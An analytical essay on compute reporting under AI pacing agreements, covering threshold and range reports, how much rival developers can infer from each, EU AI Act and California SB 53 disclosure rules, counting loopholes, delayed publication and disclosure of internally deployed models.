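This assumes that rivals don't take the limit as a clue. Rivals who think every frontier developer would train larger models if allowed to may guess that "below" means "just below". A rival that assumed A had used between 4 and 5 × 10²⁶ would put A's efficiency between 1 and 5, a range nearly as narrow as the one from the exact figure. The guess would be wrong for A, which used only 3.4 × 10²⁶. But if the limit does hold developers back, the guess would often be right, and a threshold report would reveal a good deal more than the bit count suggests.

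A bigger problem is that outsiders can rarely detect a developer's false claim to be below the threshold. Researchers at Epoch AI tested their method of estimating training compute from benchmark scores on models whose training compute they knew. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0. For DeepSeek-V2, which was trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, the method gave 4.6 × 10²⁴. They don't use the method for reasoning models, which score higher by using more compute when they answer.

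This kind of check casts suspicion on efficient developers. A's scores match what the reference method would reach with 10²⁷ FLOP, so anyone who assumed typical efficiency would conclude that A had used twice the limit. A could rebut this by publishing its exact figure or explaining its methods, but it wanted to keep both private. The developer with the most to keep private may therefore find it hardest to get its honest report believed, unless someone else has seen its records.

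### What existing laws make public

The EU has the most developed threshold rule, which gives some audiences more detail than others. A developer whose model passes 10²⁵ FLOP must send the European Commission its compute estimate to two significant figures and describe the method. That estimate is as precise as the figure A declined to publish, but the Commission receives it in confidence.

Article 52(6) of the Act, in the text reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it current, while protecting trade secrets. The Commission does not appear to have published the list yet. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), from the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin, treats two of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models as posing systemic risk because of their size and their place at the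 frontier, and cites no official list.

Even once the list of systemic-risk models is published, a rival won't be able to tell for certain from it whether a model passed 10²⁵. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer over the threshold can argue that its model is nonetheless less capable than the most advanced ones, and the model loses its systemic-risk status if the Commission agrees. The Commission can also designate a model that used less compute.

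For now, a rival's assurance comes from knowing that a regulator can ask questions. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* explains that, since 2 August 2026, its AI Office can demand information, request access to models and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the office sent its first formal requests on 29 August. The Commission did not name the companies that received the safety-related requests.

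The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. This gap matters for pacing because a developer might keep its largest model in-house to speed up its own research, and rivals would very much want to know about that run.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original run. A developer that releases a model above the threshold must publish a transparency report by the time of release, covering matters such as the model's intended uses, but the report does not have to state the compute. The report is only weak evidence that the model crossed the threshold, because a developer can publish the same kind of document for a smaller model. Readers also get this evidence at release,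 long after training has ended.

As *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recounts, President Biden's 2023 executive order set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and a much lower one of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. A rule the Commerce Department proposed in September 2024 would have come closer to giving the US federal government early warning, because it covered planned training as well as training in progress. President Trump revoked the order on taking office.

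These rules use a threshold to decide which developers have further duties to the public or a regulator, such as safety testing or incident reporting, and none of them limits compute itself. This is a sensible use of a rough measure, but lawmakers chose the thresholds to fit the models they wanted to cover, and those thresholds go out of date.

### When everyone is over the line

Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released in March 2023, used about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would put it over the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ before the AI Act became law. By around the middle of 2025, Epoch had found 33 models that probably used at least 10²⁵ FLOP and 22 more that it could not rule out. Once outsiders are 99% sure that a frontier model is over the threshold, a truthful report of whether it crossed gives them less than a tenth of a bit of information on average.

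Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how quickly this happens. They assumed that the compute available for AI would grow about fourfold a year and that 30–40% of it would go to training models that developers release. They divided that share between large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023, and ran the calculation 1,000 times to get a range of results.

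| Threshold | 2025 | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10²⁵ FLOP, total by end of year | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10²⁶, total by end of year | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 81 (45–148) |
| Above 10²⁷, total by end of year | 0 | 2 (0–5) | 27 (9–56) |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest model, new that year | 14 (7–25) | 15 (6–29) | 15 (7–35) |

The figures are medians with 90% intervals. When Kumar and Manning ran the model on 2020–2023, the intervals contained every observed count. This is weaker evidence than a match with new data would be, because they had fitted the model to data that included those years. The direction of the result is still hard to doubt, because at fivefold growth a year, the frontier takes about 17 months to move from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ and about another 17 to reach 10²⁷.

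Lawmakers can raise a threshold, but they may be slow to do it. The European Commission is supposed to adjust the EU's threshold when technology requires it. In April 2026, the journalist Luca Bertuzzi (2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update, that tens of models would probably cross the threshold within months, and that the Commission had not committed to a change. *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) describes an internal document in which the Commission also gave low priority to the criteria for designating models by means other than the threshold.

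A limit in a pacing agreement can have the opposite problem of being too high. If the parties set it at 10²⁸ FLOP to make sure everyone signs, every developer could truthfully report "below" for years without scaling back its training.

### Tying the threshold to the largest model

Kumar and Manning consider a threshold that moves with the frontier. For example, a regulator would look up the largest existing model every three months, and any new model more than a tenth of its size would cross the threshold. The advantage is that the number of models over the threshold each year stays at around 15, as the last row of the table shows. Kumar and Manning add that whether a moving threshold is better than a fixed one also depends on how much of a model's risk comes from the absolute amount of compute and how much from its size relative to the frontier.

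A threshold set as a fraction of the largest training run can reveal how much compute the leader used. If the regulator sets the threshold at a tenth of that run and publishes it, anyone can multiply by ten to get the run's size. The regulator could instead use a public estimate of the largest run, or round the threshold to one of a few fixed values, but the threshold would then be less accurate.

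A threshold set at a tenth of the largest model's training compute also depends heavily on that one model. The largest on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list was xAI's Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which would have put the threshold at 4.6 × 10²⁵. Six of the 25 models with a numerical estimate would have been over it. Without Grok-3, the largest would have been Claude Opus 4, at a speculative 1.5 × 10²⁶, and 18 of the remaining 24 would have been over the threshold. One developer's decision to train a very large model, or one analyst's error in estimating its compute, would therefore have changed the status of 13 other models.

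A more basic objection for pacing is that a threshold that rises with the largest model doesn't hold anyone back, because the leader raises it by training a larger one. The parties could instead base the limit on past runs, for example by agreeing that no run may use more than twice the compute of the previous year's largest run. That would cap the rate of growth, and each developer could still report only "below" or "above". But developers would need to know how much compute last year's largest run used, so the limit would still leak that figure, though it would be a year old.

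### What the count leaves out

A developer close to the limit can often stay officially under it by shifting compute to work the rules don't count. There is no standard way to count training compute, but *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* observes that the term usually refers to the final pre-training run alone, without fine-tuning. Under that definition, a developer could stop pre-training at 4.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, use as much again for reinforcement learning, and report "below". Such a case is no longer unusual, because developers now use a lot of compute for reinforcement learning. Bertuzzi (2025), in *Inside the EU’s headache to designate AI models ‘with systemic risk’*, reported that the technique was already straining the EU's criterion before the rules took effect.

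Synthetic data raises a similar problem. A developer can use a lot of compute running one model to write training material for another, even though this step involves no training. In distillation, a new model learns from the outputs of a stronger "teacher", so much of the compute behind the new model's abilities went into the teacher.

In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) make the fullest argument for counting broadly. They want developers to count everything a project spends, whether or not it contributes to the final model. Their main example is DeepSeek-V3, whose developer reported direct costs of under $6 million. That figure left out the cost of training DeepSeek-R1, a more powerful model that V3 partly learned from. They argue that the Frontier Model Forum's narrower rules would open the same kind of loophole, and note that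 the Forum represents the companies whose compute is being counted.

| | Frontier Model Forum | European Commission | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating private synthetic data | no rule | counts, including rejected samples | counts |
| Training a teacher model | no specific rule | left out | counts |
| Versions the developer discards | left out | left out if people only learn lessons from them | counts |
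| Repeating calculations to save memory | left out | left out | counts |
| Work that only reduces risk | no rule | evaluations and red-teaming left out | left out, with a justification |
| Tolerance | approximations that change the total by under 5% | 30% of the estimate | documented estimates, with margins for regulators to set |

The differences between counting rules are large enough to change whether a project crosses the threshold. Suppose A's 3.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP covers the final model's pre-training and reinforcement learning. A also spent 0.8 × 10²⁶ generating private data, 1.5 × 10²⁶ training the teacher that generated it and 0.5 × 10²⁶ on versions it discarded. The total is 3.4 × 10²⁶ under the Forum's rules, if A assumes it can leave out synthetic data because the rules don't mention it. It is 4.2 × 10²⁶ under the Commission's rules and 6.2 × 10²⁶ under those of Casper and colleagues.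 A could honestly report the same project as below the limit under the first two sets of rules and above it under the third.

Repeated calculations could matter nearly as much. To save memory, a developer can discard intermediate results and recalculate them when needed. Doing this throughout adds a second forward pass, or about two operations per parameter per token on top of the usual six. The Forum leaves these operations out because they don't improve the model. But an observer who counted everything the chips did would get a total up to a third higher than the developer's, and the parties would have to know this in advance to avoid mistaking the difference for cheating.

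The right count depends on what the agreement is meant to slow. The Forum's rules make sense for limiting how capable any single model becomes, since a discarded version adds nothing to the one that survives. But they miss most of the activity that an agreement to slow research would need to count. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. A limit on final runs alone might push developers to do more research on efficient methods. The Commission's count expressly leaves out exploratory research that leads to more efficient training.

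Broad counting also makes the total depend more on judgement. Developers share research between projects, and Casper and colleagues accept that it will sometimes be unclear which experiments belong to which model. The more shared research the count includes, the less a report of "below" means when the total is near the threshold.

The other way to stay below the limit is to split the compute across several models. The Commission adds up the compute when a developer merges separately trained models into one, and the Forum does the same when a developer trains them further together. But the Forum counts models that were never trained jointly as separate, even if they work as one product. A developer could train ten specialist models at 4.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP each, add software that sends each question to the right one, and report ten runs below the limit. A limit on each developer's total for the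 year would prevent this, but it would also restrict ordinary work on small models.

A developer can also split a run with another company. Under the EU guidelines, a company that modifies another's model generally takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original compute. If a pacing agreement copied that rule, A could train to 4.9 × 10²⁶ and a partner could add 1.6 × 10²⁶ without either reporting a crossing. Casper and colleagues would treat companies in a formal partnership as one developer, which covers this case if a contract documents the partnership.

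A developer could also lower its compute count by releasing models or data openly. Casper and colleagues exempt freely available models and data because developers often can't trace the compute behind them. To stop a developer from publishing a half-trained model and restarting its count from zero, they suggest still counting the compute behind anything it released itself in roughly the previous six months. The Commission's guidelines exclude the compute behind publicly accessible synthetic data and have no comparable waiting period, so a developer could lower its total by publishing the data it generated, although its rivals could then use that data too.

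Casper and colleagues would add a separate cost threshold to the compute threshold. A developer that replaces machine-written data with the work of paid experts uses less compute but spends more money, so staying under both thresholds is harder than staying under one. They also want each developer to keep an itemised account, with reasons for every estimate and exemption. This would make a report that a developer is below the threshold far easier to check. But it would also show how A divides its compute between data, teachers, failed versions and the final model. Rivals could learn more from that breakdown than from the exact total, so A could show the account only to someone who would keep it confidential.

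## Reporting a range instead of a number

A threshold report leaves rivals unable to tell how far a run was from the limit. If a developer reports "below" for a year and then "above", the others get no warning, and they can't tell whether the run was 5% too large or ten times too large. A range report can fill some of that gap. The parties publish a list of ranges in advance, and each developer states which one its run falls in. (A threshold report is the simplest version, with two ranges and one edge between them.)

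### Choosing the ranges

How to space the edges of the ranges is the easiest choice. If the edges came every 10²⁶ FLOP, Developer A would report its 3.4 × 10²⁶ as "3 to 4 × 10²⁶", which is close to an exact figure, while a much smaller developer could stay in the bottom range whatever it did. The same spacing would also reveal more about A every year, without anyone having decided that it should. At fivefold growth a year, A's runs would reach nearly 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 18 months, and the range it reported would then give its compute to within about 1%.

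Logarithmic spacing avoids this problem. The upper limit of each range is the same multiple of its lower limit, so every developer reports with the same relative precision. Each range might cover a factor of ten (a decade) or about 3.16 (a half-decade).

The width of the ranges determines how often developers move between them. At the rate compute for the largest training runs is growing, it takes about 17 months to cross a range that spans a factor of ten, and just under nine months to cross one that spans a factor of about 3.2. If the top of a range were a thousand times the bottom, a developer could triple its compute several times without leaving it.

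The parties also have to decide whether to change the ranges as compute grows. If the top range is "more than 10²⁷", the list stops distinguishing between developers once they all pass 10²⁷. A list that continues upwards indefinitely avoids this problem and never needs revising. If the list is revised and developers report old runs again, the old and new ranges together can reveal more than either does alone. For example, a run reported first as "1 to 10 × 10²⁶" and then as "2 to 20 × 10²⁶" must lie between 2 and 10 × 10²⁶. New ranges should therefore apply only to new runs.

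### Putting an edge at the limit

The limit in A's agreement is 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Outsiders estimate that A's run used between 1 × 10²⁶ and 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and they start out 73% confident that A complied. The table shows what they would learn from five ranges, all of which contain A's true figure.

| Range reported (× 10²⁶ FLOP) | Width | Leakage | Chance that A kept the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | decade | 0 bits | 73% |
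| 3.16 to 10 | half-decade | 1.1 bits | 44% |
| 3.16 to 5.62 | quarter-decade | 1.9 bits | 80% |
| 0.5 to 5 | decade | 0.45 bits | 100% |
| 1.58 to 5 | half-decade | 0.9 bits | 100% |

The range from 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ contains every value outsiders already thought possible, so reporting it reveals nothing and doesn't change their confidence that A complied. Narrowing the range to a half-decade rules out the values below 3.16 × 10²⁶, all of which would have complied, so the chance that A stayed within the limit falls to 44%. A quarter-decade range reveals more and leaves a one-in-five chance that A exceeded the limit, because the limit is inside that range too.

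If a range has an edge at the limit, the report shows whether training compute was above or below the limit, even if the range spans a factor of ten. It then reveals as much to rivals as a threshold report does. Parties that want assurance should therefore agree to put an edge at the limit before they argue about the range's width. If the agreement has several limits, each needs its own edge.

Shifting the half-decade ranges so that an edge falls at the limit leaks more information on average, although A's case doesn't show this. Averaged over all the figures A might have had to report, the shifted ranges leak about 1.5 bits, compared with 1.0 for half-decades with edges at 10²⁶ and 3.16 × 10²⁶, because three of the shifted ranges overlap the outside estimate and only two of the others do.

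How much a range reveals about efficiency depends on where the true figure lies within it. A's training compute is just above the bottom of the range from 3.16 to 10 × 10²⁶. Using that range and A's benchmark scores, a rival would conclude that A was at most 6.3 times as efficient as the reference method. The exact figure would only have lowered this upper bound to 5.9. If A had instead reported the range from 1.58 to 5 × 10²⁶, the upper bound would have been 13.

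Badly placed range edges may also push developers to disclose more than the agreement requires. If A's report cut rivals' confidence to 44%, A would want to add that its run was below 5 × 10²⁶. Once a few developers had done that, rivals would suspect those that gave only the required range.

### What repeated reports reveal

A developer whose compute moves from one range to the next must have been close to the boundary between them at some point between the two reports. More frequent reports let rivals estimate its compute more precisely.

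Suppose A's run takes 100 days at a steady 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP a day, and A reports every week which half-decade its running total has reached. The total passes 1.58 × 10²⁶ FLOP on day 47, between the reports on days 42 and 49. A rival who knows when the run began can divide 1.58 × 10²⁶ by 49 and by 42 to get a daily rate of 3.2 to 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the rival also learns that training stopped on day 100, it can infer a total of 3.2 to 3.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP. This reveals 3.8 bits, compared with 0.9 for the final range alone. If A had reported only on day 91 and at the end, rivals could have narrowed the final range only slightly, from 1.58–5 × 10²⁶ to 1.7–5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

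Rivals can use the same reasoning on a series of finished runs. If a developer's largest run grows steadily, then when it enters a higher range it can be above the edge by no more than the growth since its last report:

highest multiple of the edge = (annual growth) ^ (years between reports)

If a developer's total compute grows fivefold a year, it grows by a factor of 1.14 between monthly reports, 1.5 between quarterly reports and 5 between annual ones. A developer whose latest quarterly report is the first to place it above 5 × 10²⁶ is therefore probably below 7.5 × 10²⁶. Real developers train large models at irregular intervals and in uneven steps, so the estimate would be rougher in practice. Reporting less often would reveal less, but the parties would also learn of a breach later. They should at least report on fixed dates, because a report triggered by crossing a threshold reveals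 the total at that moment almost exactly.

### Combining ranges for different quantities

Training compute can be calculated from the chips and training time, or from the model's parameters and training data. If a developer reports ranges for all four, a rival can calculate a range for compute each way and keep only the values that fall in both.

A might have used about 100,000 chips as fast as Nvidia's H100 for 100 days at 40% utilisation to train a model with 750 billion parameters on 75 trillion tokens. Suppose it reports each of these quantities as a range covering a factor of two:

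- 75,000 to 150,000 chips for three to six months gives 2.3 to 9.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, if the rival guesses the chip and its utilisation correctly.
- 500 billion to 1 trillion parameters and 50 to 100 trillion tokens give 1.5 to 6 × 10²⁶.

Only values from 2.3 to 6 × 10²⁶ fit both. If A also reports that its compute was between 1.58 and 5 × 10²⁶, the rival can narrow the range to 2.3 to 5 × 10²⁶, and the leak rises from 0.9 bits to 1.5. That is modest because the ranges are wide and overlap heavily. The calculation from the model is also less reliable for designs that use only some of their parameters on each token. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, a report for the EU, also warns that compute is hard to estimate for complex architectures. Even so, the parties should judge a range for compute together with everything else developers disclose.

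### The EU's documentation form

The EU already has a scheme that gives different recipients the same compute figure at different levels of precision. The scheme is in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (2025), part of a voluntary code that developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories agree to document each model they put on the EU market, and they can use the chapter's Model Documentation Form to do so. The form specifies which information goes to the Commission's AI Office, to national authorities and to companies that build products on the model.

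| Item | AI Office | National authorities | Companies building on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | two significant figures | order of magnitude | nothing |
| Training time | days elapsed and chip-days, to one significant figure | under 1 month, 1–3, 3–6 or over 6 months | nothing |
| Parameters | two significant figures | one of eight ranges, the highest being over 1 trillion | the same range |
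| Size of the training data | two significant figures | one significant figure | nothing |
| Training energy | two significant figures | two significant figures | nothing |

Developers send out the compute figures only when the AI Office requests them. The request must state its legal basis and purpose and cover only what is strictly necessary. National authorities have to make their requests through the AI Office. Recipients must keep the information confidential and protect it against cyberattack. The developer keeps old versions of the form until ten years after the model reaches the market, so the AI Office could later compare a coarse figure with the precise one behind it. The code encourages developers to consider publishing some of the information, but doesn't require it.

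A pacing agreement could copy this arrangement by giving one body a precise figure and everyone else coarser ones, but two details need fixing.

The form gives 10²⁴ as an example of an "order of magnitude" but doesn't define the term. If it means the exponent in scientific notation, A's 3.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP has an order of magnitude of 10²⁶. If it means the nearest power of ten on a log scale, the answer is 10²⁷, because the halfway point is 3.16 × 10²⁶. Under the first reading, the edges of the reported ranges coincide with two EU thresholds: 10²⁵ FLOP, above which the law presumes systemic risk, and 10²³, above which the Commission presumes that a model is general-purpose, as Sayssa (2025) notes in *Training compute*. A national authority could then tell which side of each threshold a model was on. Under the second reading, "10²⁵" covers about 3.2 × 10²⁴ to 3.2 × 10²⁵, so the model could be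 on either side of the systemic-risk threshold.

The other items also make it possible to narrow the compute range considerably. If "order of magnitude" means the exponent, a national authority would learn from it only that A's compute was between 1 and 10 × 10²⁶. But it could also obtain A's parameter range, 500 billion to 1 trillion, and its data size to one significant figure, 8 × 10¹³ tokens. Six times parameters times tokens gives 2.3 to 5.1 × 10²⁶, provided the main run dominates the total and uses every parameter. The energy figure may reveal even more, because national authorities can get it as precisely as the AI Office does. An official who could convert energy into operations to within 30% would put A's run between about 2.6 and 4.4 × 10²⁶. A scheme that reports compute as a range therefore has to report energy as a range too.

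Developers don't have to publish the form, so the public can't judge how carefully they fill it in. The EU's public disclosure rules for training data give a better idea of how developers behave when they have to choose a range.

### A public range that stopped separating models

Since August 2025, developers have had to publish a summary of the content used to train each new general-purpose model they release in the EU. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides three ranges for text: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and over 10 trillion. It also provides three ranges each for images, audio and video. The Commission calls these ranges "very broad" and says it was balancing public transparency against trade secrets. Developers don't have to report training compute in the summary.

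Developers were slow to comply. According to Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025), OpenAI, Google and Mistral had published only short descriptions of their new models' training data by December 2025. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, March 2026) reported finding summaries to assess from small and open-source developers and from Microsoft, but none from OpenAI, Google or xAI.

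The AI Accountability Lab had found 39 summaries by 7 August 2026, five days after the Commission gained the power to impose fines. Later that month, the Commission sent its first formal requests, and Mondaq reports that the recipients included more than 30 companies that had not published a summary. The lab's latest count, in *GPAI Training Transparency*, is 80 summaries and 46 models that appear to need one but don't have it. The timing suggests that the threat of fines helped, although developers also released many new models in this period.

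Developers seem to have filled in the size ranges more readily than many other parts. Maynard's *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record* compared 11 entries and found a text range for each. Google had refused to give its training compute even to one significant figure, but it chose the top range for all four kinds of data, though it answered only three of six questions about where the data came from.

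But choosing the top range, "more than 10 trillion" tokens, revealed almost nothing about a frontier model, because outsiders already estimate that such models train on tens or hundreds of trillions. Six of Maynard's 11 entries were in that range, among them Grok 4.5, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro and an open model with only three billion parameters. Training a model of that size on 10 trillion tokens takes about 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP, less than a thousandth of A's run, yet A would choose the same range. The middle range is no more informative, since its top is 10,000 times its bottom.

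The ranges also don't show growth. OpenAI chose "more than 10 trillion" for GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and again nine months later in its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Anthropic gave the same answer in its *Public Summary of Training Content Claude Opus 5* (2026). OpenAI's answer for Astra also covers "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle". OpenAI can safely promise this because further training only adds data and the top range has no upper limit. The missing upper limit also means that a developer reporting only an open-ended top range can never show that it stayed under a cap.

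In *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal*, Maynard expects growing pressure for finer ranges or actual numbers, and points out that nobody outside the companies audits the answers. For a pacing agreement, it would be easier to add higher ranges before developers reach them than to persuade developers to accept finer ones afterwards. The template is only limited evidence that frontier developers would accept ranges for compute, because the law compelled them to answer and they gave up little by answering.

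### Comparing a run with an earlier one

A developer can also describe a run relative to one it has already finished, for example as "no more than twice our last run". This suits limits on growth: if the parties agree that no run may use more than twice the compute of the developer's largest run the year before, each can state that it complied without revealing how much compute either run used. A relative statement can't show that a run stayed under a fixed limit, such as 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, unless the reader also knows the size of the earlier run.

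Suppose A's earlier run used 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP and that figure becomes public, perhaps through a court case or a former employee. "No more than twice" then means that the new run used at most 3.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Rivals know that A kept the limit, and the leak is only 0.8 bits. If A had said "between 1.5 and 2 times", rivals would have the same assurance, but they could also place the run between 2.7 and 3.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a leak of 2.9 bits.

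If A describes every new run as 1.5 to 2 times the size of the previous one, a rival who learns the size of any run can also estimate the runs before and after it. Each step widens the rival's range by a factor of only 1.33, so four runs away it is still no wider than a half-decade (a factor of about 3.2). A might have made the earlier statements years before, when it expected the size of that run to stay secret, and it can't take them back.

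The comparison also needs a fixed baseline. A developer that trains three models a year, each twice the size of the last, could truthfully report "no more than twice our last run" every time while growing eightfold over the year. It could also train one unusually large model just before the agreement starts, so that later runs have more room to grow. Comparing each run with the largest one finished in the previous calendar year would reveal the repeated doubling. The parties would still have to agree on a starting figure, and have someone check it, to address the oversized first run.

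Developers already make relative statements about training compute in public, usually to show that a run was large. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that Astra came from its largest-ever training run, on more than 100,000 chips. If those chips were only as fast as H100s and ran at 40% utilisation, they would perform at least 10²⁶ operations a month. Rivals who learned how long the run lasted could work out a minimum for its compute, but checking that a run stayed under a limit requires a maximum.

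## Publishing after a delay

A developer that won't name even a wide range today may agree to publish the exact figure later, because training secrets quickly become less useful to rivals. Developer A's exact figure and benchmark scores together implied that its efficiency was 1.5 to 5.9 times that of the reference method. If efficiency across the industry improves two- to sixfold a year, typical methods will be 1.6 to 3.4 times as efficient 250 days later. Much of A's lead may have disappeared by then, so the figure would reveal less that rivals could use.

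Delaying publication reduces both what rivals learn from a compute figure and how well it assures other parties of compliance. A threshold report, by contrast, removes most of the leakage and keeps the assurance. How much assurance remains after a delay depends on which event starts the delay and on what the other parties could still do when they receive the figure.

### What starts the clock

An agreement could require publication a set time after training starts, after training ends, or after the model's public release, or it could require publication when the developer releases its next model. Suppose training runs from day 0 to day 100, and the developer releases the model on day 220 and its next model on day 420.

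| Publication rule | Day of publication | If the developer postpones its releases by 180 days | If it never releases this model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days after training ends | 130 | 130 | 130 |
| 180 days after training starts | 180 | 180 | 180 |
| 30 days after release | 250 | 430 | never |
| At the next model's release | 420 | 600 | 420, if the rule covers unreleased models |

The end of training is the earliest publication date in this example, but it is hard to pin down. Developers keep training models after the main run, so a developer that wanted to delay publication could say it hadn't finished. Waiting for the next model gives the most protection, because an exact figure is especially useful for predicting a developer's next run, which is over by then.

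Release is the natural trigger for disclosure from a company's point of view, since the company has to prepare documents for the launch anyway. It is also the easiest trigger to abuse, because the developer picks the release date and can do so after learning how large the run was. If the developer has broken the limit, it can keep that secret longer by postponing the release.

Measuring the delay from the start of training takes that choice away. The delay begins before the developer knows how the run went, and neither a longer run nor a later launch extends it. A developer could still postpone publication by calling the first month of training an experiment. But if the rules measure the delay from the first operation included in the reported total, the developer would also have to leave that month's operations out of the total, which would make the report false as well as late.

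The fixed lag also has drawbacks. Some training runs will last longer than the lag, so the developer would have to publish a running total on day 180 and a final figure later. In the example, the figure also comes out 40 days before the launch, so competitors learn that a model of a certain size is coming. The parties could avoid this in most cases by lengthening the lag to a year, but they would then learn about breaches a year late.

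### A breach that surfaces on day 250

Suppose Developer B has signed the same agreement as A, with its limit of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and trains a model with 10²⁷ FLOP at a steady rate over 100 days. It passes the limit on day 50. It releases the model 120 days after training ends and publishes the true figure 30 days after that, so its rivals learn of the breach 250 days after the run began. At fivefold growth a year, frontier compute rises over that time by a factor of:

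5 ^ (250 ÷ 365) ≈ 3.0

If the agreement is holding everyone else back, the actual frontier will have grown less. The honest parties may then have given up a factor of three in growth while they waited. A rival that responded by starting its own 100-day run would finish on day 350, when the factor is 4.7.

The others have fewer options as the days pass. Before day 50 they can prevent the breach. Until day 100 they can press B to stop early, and until day 220 they can press it not to release the model. By day 250 B's customers have been using the model for a month, and the others can only impose a penalty, such as a fine or a ban on B's next large run.

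The prospect of a penalty can still deter B from breaking the limit in the first place. Deterrence requires that:

chance of exposure × penalty > gain from the breach

If the oversized model is worth $10 million a day to B from the end of training until its rivals respond, and they respond on day 250, B gains $1.5 billion. A larger penalty would deter B if exposure were certain, but if B thought it had an even chance of getting away with a false figure, the penalty would have to exceed $3 billion. Publishing 30 days after training ends would cut the gain to $300 million. A longer delay therefore requires a heavier penalty, and the companies may have no way of imposing one. If their only sanction is to resume racing, B may be too far ahead by day 250 to care.

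Delayed publication works poorly for developers that slow down only because their rivals do, because each would have to trust for most of a year at a time that the others were slowing down too.

### Models that stay inside the company

A developer can benefit from a model without releasing it. Anthropic has said that its staff widely used Claude Mythos Preview late in the model's development and reported an average fourfold productivity gain. Under a release-based rule, a company could train past the limit, use the model to speed up its research and never have to publish anything.

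In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) propose that developers report every 90 days on any model that does privileged work inside the company, such as research, engineering or generating training data, even if customers can use it too. Developers would report sooner if their use of such models changed significantly. Charnock and colleagues consider putting this information in the documents that accompany a release, but prefer a separate report because release documents can miss internal work that isn't tied to a particular product.

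If B started using its model as soon as training ended, this schedule would reveal the model soon after day 100. That is much earlier than day 250, but still too late to stop the training run, because a model in training is not yet in use.

The proposal would also need an addition to help with pacing, because it doesn't cover training compute. The closest item is the share of a company's internal inference (the computing used to run models) used by internally deployed models, averaged over a month. Charnock and colleagues would prioritize four disclosures, which cover monitoring, capabilities, safeguards and human review of changes to the training pipeline. A pacing agreement could add the total training compute of every model in internal use.

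To limit what rivals learn, Charnock and colleagues suggest telling auditors and regulators promptly how an internal model relates to the developer's public ones, and telling the public after a short delay. They are more cautious about disclosing how a company divides its compute, because rivals that saw a sudden shift towards internal research might speed up their own. If a summary would still reveal too much, they want the figures to go only to regulators or to third parties bound by confidentiality. A channel for this partly exists, since California's SB 53 already requires quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use, and New York's RAISE Act has a similar requirement.

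They concede that outsiders will struggle to verify such reports, but argue that developers have only weak incentives to mislead, partly because published safety frameworks give regulators a written record to hold against them. That seems plausible for a description of safety practices, but it is much less plausible when a company has secretly broken a limit and its own report is the only thing likely to expose it. Outsiders do have some access: METR, an independent evaluator, has examined internal models at four developers, including Anthropic.

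### Announcing a run before it starts

Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, proposes earlier disclosure instead of a delay. Sixteen companies promised at the 2024 AI Seoul Summit to assess the risks of their models before and during training, as appropriate, and to be open about how they did it. Belfield suggests that they announce the expected compute, start date and end date before a frontier run begins, either publicly or to trusted bodies such as their home governments. He also suggests sharing the location and computing power of the cluster, the training data and the expected capabilities.

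Advance announcements are attractive for pacing because they give the others time to object. If B announced a run of 10²⁷ FLOP on day 0, the others would have 50 days to do so before the run passed the limit. Belfield also points out that the announced items can be checked against one another. Scaling laws imply rough proportions between duration, compute, data and capability, so a plan that didn't fit them would prompt questions.

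He expects companies to object that advance notice reveals their costs, likely performance and release dates to rivals, who might change their own launch plans in response. He doesn't resolve this, and says that companies must weigh the commercial harm against the benefit to society. The objection is strong because advance notice arrives when the information is most valuable to a competitor. Leaving out the compute figure wouldn't help much. If A announced 100 days of training on 100,000 chips as fast as Nvidia's H100, anyone who assumed 40% utilisation could calculate a total of 3.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

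A could instead announce publicly that it would start a run this quarter and expected to stay below 5 × 10²⁶, and give the details to a government office. Belfield thinks that sharing information publicly or with governments, rather than privately with selected competitors, should avoid problems with competition law. This applies only to the exchange of information, not to whether the companies may lawfully agree to the limit itself.

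Advance notice is weakest against deliberate cheating. B could announce 4 × 10²⁶ and continue training past that figure. On day 50, its rivals would know no more than if it had announced nothing, although they would have a dated false statement to use against it if the true figure ever came out.

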